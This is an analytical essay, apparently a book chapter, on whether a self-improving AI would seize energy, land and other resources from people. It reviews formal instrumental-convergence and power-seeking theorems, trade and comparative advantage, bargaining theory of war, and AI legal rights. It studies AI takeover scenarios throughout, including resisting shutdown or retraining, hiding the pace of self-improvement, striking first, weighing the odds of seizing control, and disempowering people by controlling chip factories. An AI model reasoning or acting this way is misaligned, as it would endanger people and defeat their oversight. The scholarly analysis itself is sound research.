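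In some orbits, solar panels get almost uninterrupted sunlight. Cooling is harder, because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Data centres used 55 GW in 2025. Supplying that much power in orbit would take about 140 square kilometres of solar panels at 30% efficiency, and getting rid of the heat would take at least 40 square kilometres of radiators, assuming they worked perfectly at 60 °C and radiated from both sides. Rockets would have to carry up the panels, radiators and computers, as well as replacements for whatever failed.

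Moving a data centre to space saves land, water and grid capacity on the ground, but for now all its materials still come from Earth, and its chips come from the same factories and need the same scarce memory. Using material from asteroids or the Moon instead would require mines, refineries and chip factories there, and nobody has built any of these.

Distance is also a problem. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and at least three minutes to reach Mars. The chips that train a large model together exchange results many times a second, so a computer on the Moon could not usefully join a training run on Earth. It could do separate work, but an AI building one large, fast machine would have a reason to keep the parts close together.

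How much this matters to people depends mainly on how fast the AI's demand grows. Suppose it takes ten years to build an industry in space that no longer needs supplies from Earth. If data centres' power use doubles every five years, it reaches about 220 GW by then, around 6% of the electricity the world generates today. The space industry could then supply further growth before Earth ran short of anything. If power use doubles every year, it reaches 57 TW, 16 times the world's present output, and all of that has to come from Earth or its immediate surroundings.

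Plentiful resources in space therefore help most if growth is slow or the AI is willing to wait. An AI that strongly preferred early results or feared a rival would have less reason to wait. Even a patient AI could use Earth as well as the rest of the solar system, unless it cared about people on Earth or had something to lose by taking what they need.

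## Does instrumental convergence show that an AI would take what people need?

Omohundro thought that an AI would take resources from people unless its designers gave it a reason not to. He told the 2008 conference that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and that an AI has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them. The chess robot, for example, needs computing power to search for moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and a utility function that counts only wins attaches no penalty to either crime. The robot would also have reason to act quickly, because, as Omohundro points out, an agent that gets resources early can use them for longer and keep others from getting them.

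The argument has few steps between the claim that resources are useful and the claim that an AI will take them. Several researchers have tried to make the argument rigorous with simplified mathematical models, and philosophers have disputed what the proofs show.

### A universe of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a model of a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions need resources and some produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. The agent gives the final condition of each region a score and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if all of its possible final conditions get the same score.

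A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually replace the energy used to make them.

Suppose that an agent is indifferent to the region where people live, so that all conditions there have the same score, and that it can get a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from people's region. This is because a plan that takes the resources and uses them elsewhere scores higher there than a plan that leaves people's region alone, and it loses nothing in people's region.

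Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may care about some regions more than others.

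Suppose the agent's region is 0000 and people's region is 1010, a pattern they need. If the agent leaves people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s, which gives it 2 units of utility. If it burns all four of people's bits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s and get 4.

Caring about people's region may not protect it. If the agent values each 1 there at 0.4, it can get at most 3.8 without burning people's 1s, so it still burns everything. If it values each 1 there at 2, it doesn't burn people's region but changes it to 1111, which is useless to people who need 1010.

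To be safe, people need an agent that puts enough value on keeping their region in the condition they need. In this example, the agent can gain at most 2 units by disturbing the pattern, so it will leave the pattern alone if it values doing so at more than 2 units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this. A little concern for people's region won't protect it if the resources are worth more to the agent elsewhere than anything it could lose there.

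Benson-Tilsen and Soares also doubt that an AI would ignore people just because there is so much more energy in space. An agent that has found a better source still has a reason to use a worse one if it is worth the effort. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold about ten times that much energy on average. They think it implausible that a superintelligent machine would decide this energy wasn't worth collecting.

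Some of the model's assumptions make taking resources look easier than it might be. The agent can act in every region at every step, so stripping people's region of resources never keeps it from doing something better elsewhere. It also knows what each plan will achieve. The model doesn't represent other agents separately, so people's resistance matters only if it makes their resources harder to take. The proofs also don't show how likely an AI is to be indifferent to people.

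### Keeping options open

Other researchers have asked what an agent would probably do if nobody knew its goal. Suppose that one action leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three. If it values the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so the agent has a three in four chance of preferring the action that leaves three outcomes open.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this idea into a theory. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define its power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

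Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- *s* is the agent's present state, and *R(s)* is the reward it receives there.
- *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the agent values the future. A reward one step later counts *γ* times as much.
- *V\*(s, γ)* is the total discounted reward that the agent gets if it starts in *s* and always acts in the best way for its goal.
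- *E* means the average over possible goals, where a goal is a way of assigning rewards to states.

The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

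The central theorem about options compares two actions, going left and going right. Suppose going right leads to different states but opens up every kind of future that going left does, and perhaps more. If the agent cannot reach those futures any other way, going right tends to be optimal, no matter how much the agent values the future.

Here, "tends to" means that if any goal's rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour going right as favour going left. This holds because every version that favours going left has a partner that favours going right, made by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

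Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so an agent that optimises its long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to stay alive than to run into a ghost, although few resemble the game's own scoring. The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this guarantee to three quarters for a small example with three other states where the agent could stay. They add that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

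These results are about options and shutdown, not energy or materials. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that value the distant future will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power from others.

Keeping options open can even lead an AI to preserve things. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The robot tends not to break the vase immediately, because that would leave it with fewer options. An AI might keep a forest or a power station intact for the same reason, though this would help people only if the AI also let them use it.

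### When one position gives more power than another

Turner and colleagues assume that an agent collects rewards step by step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes only that the agent makes a series of choices leading to some final outcome and maximises its expected utility. In this model, nobody knows the agent's utility function. Any function is possible, no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, and the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally.

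Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it could give to different outcomes. If one position lets a random agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to, because it may have no use for the extra possibilities. If the better position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, so that it can always make any outcome a little more likely, the agent will almost certainly choose that position, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might extend an agent's abilities in this way, but notes that this is an idealisation.

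Real choices rarely fit this pattern, because getting one thing usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no broader measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one a random agent will prefer.

Suppose that there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6. An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Their expected utilities are:

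| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants power to avoid a disaster, while the hard-to-please agent wants it to bring about the one thing it values. Nobody can say which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is.

The difficulty matters less for an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is the best possible position for any goal, and a position close to it is nearly as good. An AI with a good chance of reaching such a position might therefore accept large losses and risks to get there. But if AIs are among many competing powers, none of which can hope for anything like absolute power, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting how they will behave.

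Gaining power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. If friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to defer to each other. Such competition is more likely over electricity, since two users cannot consume the same kilowatt-hour.

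### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that arguments of this kind run together three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: Some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some of the same things.
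- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things (Goal Pursuit) because those things would help them achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization). But an agent can have several goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the others for one. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were certain not to get caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Very few people seek power over the whole world, partly because they fear failing, but also because most don't find the prospect appealing.

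An AI with slightly wrong goals could still be harmless, for example if it cared a little too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad describes two ways misalignment could be severe enough to matter. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI cares far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm to people. The Bit Universe agent that values people's 1s at 0.4 shows the effect of underweighting.

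Thorstad accepts that training sometimes produces the wrong goals. One AI, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But many such examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models have learned a great deal about what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right reasons without being guided by them. Experiments on models that act as agents are a better test.

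### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad also has three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that they prove a result about shutdown when the disputed claim is that AIs will disempower people. An AI trying to disempower people would probably resist shutdown, but an AI could also resist shutdown for other reasons. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power when it is in a good position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An AI that wanted to save the whales would seek that kind of power. It might harm people if it wanted to save the whales by any means, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to want that.

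The Dreamland case is a challenge to counting options. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled goals favour going there at least as much as staying out.

Thorstad argues that if AIs really behaved like this, people could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. But a sophisticated AI might notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and value Dreamland about as much as shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but if it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, and the theorem's conclusion about shutdown depends on that number.

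Defenders of the theorem could reply that no real Dreamland would be large enough, because an AI that stayed outside could count sheep too. It would have every option available inside, plus others. This would save the conclusion about shutdown, but counting options would still be a questionable method, because engineers can describe the same world with ten states or ten billion without changing the AI.

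Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents act on their own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even if most ways of shuffling those numbers among the states would make it stay on.

The shuffled versions would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad offers the analogy of a person who could help an old woman across the street or rob her. Blackmail and murder are also possible, so most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would favour a crime. But that doesn't mean the person could easily have become a criminal, because people don't get their values by shuffling. An AI doesn't either, since its developers try to train it to behave well. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect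 it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks which choices it would be likely to make. Gallow finds that the AI would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep its desires as they are, and choices that give it more options later. A bias means only that the AI is more likely to choose an option than if it picked at random. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

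This is consistent with the example in which one action leads to the agent's favourite outcome three times in four, because that agent prefers to have more choices later. The disagreement is about whether getting resources also means having more choices. In a single choice between taking some electricity and leaving it, an AI with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. A bias towards taking it appears if the AI can then use the electricity in several ways and taking it doesn't rule out as many other possibilities.

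Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. If a machine's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving itself or gathering resources first would delay the delivery. The same reasoning applied to the agent that had 15 periods to make as many units as it could and had reason not to upgrade.

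Some of Gallow's opponents have replied that a superintelligence would find resources much less costly to acquire. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about the AI's desires. Gallow is partly right, since an AI that strongly disliked stealing would count theft as costly however clever it was. But a plan also costs time and energy that the AI could have used for something else, and a more capable AI can often carry out the same plan with less of both.

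Random desires are a poor model of real ones. The calculation treats the AI's attitude to one possible world as unrelated to its attitude to a very similar one. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't have desires like that. It would have a much stronger reason to acquire resources than an AI with random desires, while an AI that developers had successfully trained to stay within its budget would have a weaker one.

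### Compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions what it means to say that resources help with almost any goal. An action can only help compared with some alternative. The claim seems obvious at first because an agent can use energy directly, or sell what it doesn't need and buy something more useful, so more energy always seems better than less.

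Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. That alternative can't always be doing nothing. A job applicant who will be hired only if they leave the university alone is helped by doing nothing, even though doing nothing can't be better than itself. The claim that acquiring enormous amounts of energy would help an AI is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative. Building a power station might help an AI prove a theorem if the alternative is sitting idle, but not if it could prove the theorem on the computers it already has.

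This is a smaller problem for Benson-Tilsen and Soares than for informal versions of the argument, because they specify that the agent compares the best plan that uses resources from people's region with the best plan that doesn't. Whether their conclusion applies to a real AI then depends on how well it could do without those resources.

Even if an AI has some reason to acquire vast resources, Sharadin thinks that reason would probably be very weak. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. But a state that attacked its neighbours would also risk a great deal, since they could fight back, while an AI much stronger than people might have little to fear. Modest concern for people would then keep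 the AI from taking what they own only if it outweighed nearly the whole value of those possessions to the AI.

### Indifference and training

Defenders of the argument reply that an AI would take what people need even if it were only indifferent to them, like the agent in the Bit Universe, and not hostile. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's well-known version, in which the AI neither hates nor loves people but can use their atoms for something else.

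This reply somewhat weakens Thorstad's comparison with robbing a bank. People who would refuse to rob one have a motive not to, such as concern for others. An AI would need a similar motive, and intelligence alone doesn't supply it. Thorstad answers that an AI needs much less than perfect moral learning to conclude that switching itself off would be better than disempowering humanity. But for that conclusion to hold it back, the AI must also care which option is better.

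So the dispute depends largely on training. Tarsney sets out the case for worrying about an AI's default tendencies even though developers try to train out the bad ones. A very intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, and developers may find it hard to confirm before release that it has the one they wanted. If they are wrong about a very capable AI, they may not get another chance. Tarsney says a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

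Tarsney doesn't claim that the chance is that high. He is unsure how hard it will be to train such tendencies out, and he doesn't argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals. An AI might also be averse to seeking power. Someone who knew nothing about its goals would consider an attraction to power just as likely, but developers can train for the aversion.

Omohundro never claimed that the danger was unavoidable. He recommends giving AIs cooperative goals and restraining them with laws and enforcement, much as societies restrain people who have no conscience. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise think developers can avoid the outcome they describe, either by not building powerful maximisers or by giving them goals that include the right concern for the places where people live.

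### Applied to self-improvement

If developers have told a self-improving AI to design a better model, more chips and electricity will usually help, whatever other goals it has. This follows from what the work requires and doesn't depend on theorems about random goals. Those theorems matter more for an AI with an unrelated goal, which would seek resources or improve itself only as a means to that goal.

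A resource can be useful to an AI even when having more of it would add little. Omohundro argues that a rational agent divides its resources among different uses until an extra unit would be equally valuable in each. An AI with plenty of chips but no new ideas to test would gain little from more chips. How much it would sacrifice for another chip depends on how much that chip would add.

Whether an AI would take resources even if this harmed people catastrophically depends on further facts about its values, alternatives and strength. It would have to care too little about the harm to be deterred. Taking the resources would also have to be better, by its own standards, than writing more efficient software, building in space or buying what it needs. And it would have to be strong enough to succeed.

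Self-improvement could change how these considerations compare, even if the AI's values stayed the same. Suppose an AI assigns a penalty of 10 units to depriving a town of electricity and would gain 1 unit from using that electricity. It leaves the town alone. If each improvement doubles what it can do with the same electricity, after four improvements the electricity is worth 16 units and the penalty no longer deters it, which would be a case of rapid swamping. Swamping wouldn't happen if the AI treated the harm as something it must never do, or if a cap on its utility function kept the gain below 10. The gain might also stay small if improvements became harder to find.

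AIs are now far from absolute power, because they depend on people to build and run the power stations and chip factories they use. An AI that had improved itself a long way might be much closer, and Tarsney's results would then be a better guide to its behaviour. But it would first have to get through a period when an attempt to take control could easily fail.

Suppose absolute power is worth 1 unit of utility to an AI, and a failed attempt to take it leaves the AI with 0. If the AI expects 0.5 from continuing to work with people, it will try to take control only if its chance of success is more than 50%. If it expects 0.9, the chance must be more than 90%.

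## Would an AI take from people, trade with them or leave them alone?

Suppose an AI seeks more energy and materials, some of which people hold. It can buy from them, take from them by force or fraud, or leave them alone and look elsewhere. The best option for its goal depends on what people can offer it, how well they can fight back and how much is available elsewhere. Self-improvement can change all three factors.

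### What comparative advantage proves

The usual argument for trade is comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can use one chip either to complete 100 calculations or to direct robots that repair 10 servers, while a person can complete 1 calculation or repair 2 servers. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 calculations for every repair it makes, whereas a person gives up only half a calculation. If the AI instead gives people 4 calculations for each repair, it saves 6 calculations per repair, and a person gets 8 calculations an hour instead of 1.

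So trading is better for both sides than not trading, but this doesn't show that trading is better for the AI than taking. The world uses about 2.4 kilowatts of primary energy per person, including fuel for transport, farms and factories as well as homes. Suppose this would power one more chip. The AI would gain 12 calculations an hour by hiring a person (two repairs that each save 6) and 100 by taking the person's energy. Trade is better for the AI only if weapons, damage and the risk of defeat would reduce the gain from taking by more than 88 calculations an hour.

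Yudkowsky objected in 2024 that comparative advantage assumes both parties continue to exist. He pointed out that it did not save horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats. Nor did it stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land, which could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners would supply in exchange.

### Short of chips or short of energy

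The AI in the example had a use for more energy. If it had plenty of energy but too few chips, it would gain nothing by taking a person's 2.4 kilowatts, while hiring the person would still save it 12 calculations an hour. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think that trade could survive for this reason even if AIs became better than people at every job. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could pay them in energy or medical discoveries and save its chips for work it valued more. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would want to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

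Companies are now short of both chips and energy. In the long run, though, an AI that ran its own mines and factories could use energy to make more chips, so a shortage of chips alone would probably not last. Comparative advantage therefore protects people best while AIs still find it hard to make chips without human help.

### The case for cooperation

Some writers argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see the benefits of working with others. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade help achieve almost any goal, and J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically to gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to both that agents in their own model do trade and cooperate, but only while they gain more from it than they would from taking.

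*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that taking everything is often a bad plan, even for an AI that cares nothing for people and is too strong for any government to punish. If several such AIs control different areas and people can move between them, an AI that takes everything will drive some people to its rivals, so a patient AI takes less.

If people have nowhere to go, a single dominant AI has a stake in everything they will ever produce. It may then prefer to tax them, leaving them enough to keep working. Suppose it can take *S* now by robbing people, but would get only *s* in each later period, because they would produce less. Taxing them brings in *T* every period. If the AI values each period's income δ times as much as the previous period's, where δ is between 0 and 1, taxing is at least as good as robbing when:

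δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

The result depends on the assumption that *T* is larger than *s*, which means the AI gets more in the long run from people who keep working than from people it has robbed. If the AI could instead use their land and power stations to produce 50 units a period itself, *s* would be 50, and taxing would not be the better choice however patient the AI was. Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, so the defence fails if the AI is short of energy.

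Thompson thinks people would have some bargaining power even against an AI that had only one chance to take from them. They could produce just enough for themselves, which would leave little to steal, and ask the AI to pay in advance for anything more. The idea comes from research on how people traded with bandits in precolonial Africa. This strategy could protect goods that people have not yet made, but not land, sunlight or power stations that already exist.

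In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, can't escape it, and face an AI that cares little about the future. One safety proposal is to train AIs to care only about the near future, which may stop them from making long-term plans to gain power. But a powerful AI of this kind would also have less reason to leave people anything. Even if a patient AI avoided the worst outcome, Thompson acknowledges that it might enslave people and provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these raised their output.

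### Why two sides might fight

An AI that people could still defeat would have another reason to make a deal. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a way of dividing it that both would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses this bargaining theory of war to ask whether AIs with roughly human-level power would reach such a deal.

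Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 1 unit. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the resources. War is worth 0.4 to each, so both would do better with an equal split.

A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of 1 unit can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, there are no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from, and either side might bluff. People might also be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools.

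Even two sides that agree about the odds may fight if one is getting stronger. Suppose the resources yield 1 unit this year and 1 next year, and the winner of a war this year gets both units, minus the 20% the war destroys. People have a 90% chance of winning this year, but the AI is improving itself and will have a 90% chance next year.

Fighting now is worth 1.44 units to people (90% of 1.6) and 0.16 to the AI. Both would prefer a deal in which people got everything this year and 0.6 next year, a total of 1.6, and the AI got the remaining 0.4. But by next year the AI could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.4. People can therefore rely on at most 1 unit this year and 0.28 next year. That is less than 1.44, so they attack now, and both sides get less than they would have under the deal.

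Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI that expected people to attack it to stop it from growing stronger would have a reason to strike first, or to hide how fast it was improving. Hiding its progress would make it harder for the two sides to agree about who would win a fight.

Rapid self-improvement makes promises between people and an AI harder to trust, because it can change the balance of power before the two sides can renegotiate. If power shifts gradually, they may be able to keep adjusting the terms. The right to self-improve is also hard to bargain over, because an AI that is allowed to improve itself even a little will be in a stronger position the next time they negotiate. An off switch is hard to agree on for a similar reason, since an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute.

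*Freeing Thucydides* is more optimistic about commitments. It suggests that AIs could work out binding agreements between countries, and points out that even rivals with incompatible goals should prefer a lottery, weighted by their chances of winning, to a costly war. But people would have to trust the AIs that drew up the agreement, which may be possible in a dispute between two countries but is much harder in one between people and AIs.

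A war, if it started, might also be hard to limit. Countries sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. He also recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement.

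These arguments apply only while people could put up a serious fight. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the resources. It can then expect to get about 98% of the resources by fighting, so it will reject any deal that leaves people more than about 2%. Goldstein compares a conflict with a vastly stronger AI to people stepping on anthills, which we can explain without a theory of bargaining.

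### Would legal rights for AIs help?

AIs are at present the property of the companies that build them. If an AI's goals differ from its owner's, the owner has a reason to retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts will support the owner. Salib and Goldstein argue that a fairly powerful AI would therefore have a reason to attack people in general, not just its owner. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

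| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People don't attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

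Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one that exchanges computing time for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack, so both sides would gain more by continuing to trade.

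The figures are only illustrative, but the argument depends on a long future of trade that both sides value highly. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This holds only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 units, so attacking is still the better option.

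An AI would also gain more by attacking if it expected fewer than 1,667 further trades, which it might if self-improvement would soon make people's work useless to it. Even if trade could go on indefinitely, each side would still do better to attack if it was sure the other was about to. Salib and Goldstein recognise this last problem, and hope that granting AIs rights would show them that people intended to cooperate.

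Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but a self-improving AI might become able to replace its human partners' work completely within a few years, which rarely happens between human trading partners.

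Rights could also make AIs easier to govern. A court can fine an AI that owns property, but an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has little to lose. But an AI could also spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on it not building up the power to harm people, and they would not give it a right to improve itself. If people expected an AI to become much stronger than them, the AI would have little reason to trust their promises.

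Withholding that right from AIs would not be enough. Companies are already using AI to build more capable AI, and a sudden increase in an AI's power would threaten an agreement no matter who ordered it.

### The price of sparing Earth

An AI might also leave people alone because it had plenty of resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to Frank Tipler, who argued in 2015 that powerful AIs will ignore us because resources are so abundant. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by letting Earth keep its share.

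Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an AI would need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even if it lost very little by doing so. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's roughly $170 billion fortune is $77. Nobody should expect Arnault to give them $77 just because he can easily afford it. Similarly, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would do slightly better by its own standards if it left no gap for Earth. It would leave one only if it wanted something that the gap made possible.

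To spare Earth, the AI would have to leave a gap in its collectors for sunlight and also direct their waste heat away from Earth. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than Earth is and released their heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun. Sunlight through the gap would bring the total to about twice today's level, making Earth far too hot for people.

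An AI that also wanted Earth's rock and metal would give up much more by leaving the planet intact, because Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. It would give up less if it could use the Sun's matter, which *On Eating the Sun* describes as a promising material for computers. The Sun has about 330,000 times Earth's mass. But if the AI took the Sun apart, people would need another source of light and heat.

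All these comparisons assume that the AI can already work on a large scale in space. Until it can, sparing Earth completely would mean hardly growing at all. The AI might still give up fairly little by leaving people enough to live on. People use about 20 terawatts of primary energy, compared with the 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. But they also need farmland, water and a tolerable climate, so the AI would have to leave them much more than 20 terawatts.

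### Would a little concern be enough?

An AI that cared about people only slightly might still spare them if doing so used few resources. Suppose it values all the Sun's energy at 1 unit and values each part of that energy equally. The sunlight that reaches Earth is then worth slightly less than half a billionth of a unit. If the AI valued people's survival at a billionth of a unit, it would let them keep the sunlight.

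The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might well care about people this much, pointing to the kindness that people show. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, largely agrees, while Soares disputes Christiano's argument. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so even people who won't give a stranger $77 may spend about a thousandth of their wealth on others. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the comparison with Arnault only to show that great wealth doesn't make someone pay for things they don't want.

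Other readers doubted that slight concern for people would be enough, because it would have to outweigh everything the AI would give up by keeping them alive. If the AI valued Earth's matter at three millionths of a unit and people's survival at a billionth of a unit, it would still take the matter.

An AI might also care about the wrong thing in people. If it valued some feature of human minds, it might prefer to fill its computers with imitations of that feature, or to keep a few thousand people in a small habitat and use the rest of Earth. Either could satisfy its concern without giving most people what they need.

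Another objection is that the AI might care slightly about countless things besides people, including other species and earlier AIs, and could not spare a planet for each. One answer is that people are special because they already exist and created the first AIs, but this would protect them only if the AI thought either fact mattered.

An AI might also spare people for the sake of its reputation. One reader suggested that if an AI expected to meet other superintelligences, it could show them it was trustworthy by treating people well, which would take few of its resources. Another objected that those superintelligences might see nothing wrong with exploiting a species that couldn't fight back, in which case treating people well would prove little to them.

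### Removing people as a threat

An AI with all the resources it wants could still have a reason to act against people, because they might switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky says that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another.

Even a small risk from people could matter more to an AI than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Suppose that leaving people alone gives them a one in a million chance of building a rival that takes everything the AI has. The AI's expected loss is then about 2,200 times what it would lose by letting Earth keep its sunlight. An AI that cared about people just enough to give up that sunlight would not accept the risk for their sake.

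The AI might be able to prevent this without killing people, by destroying or controlling the factories that make advanced chips. It could leave people their farms and power stations. They would survive but be disempowered, because the AI could take the farms and power stations too whenever it chose.

The threat is most serious while the AI is only slightly stronger than people, and it shrinks as the AI's advantage grows. But in that early period the AI may still depend on people's work, so attacking them could shut it down too. That would give it a reason to wait until machines could replace people.

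## Could people lose out through markets, without any AI seizing anything?

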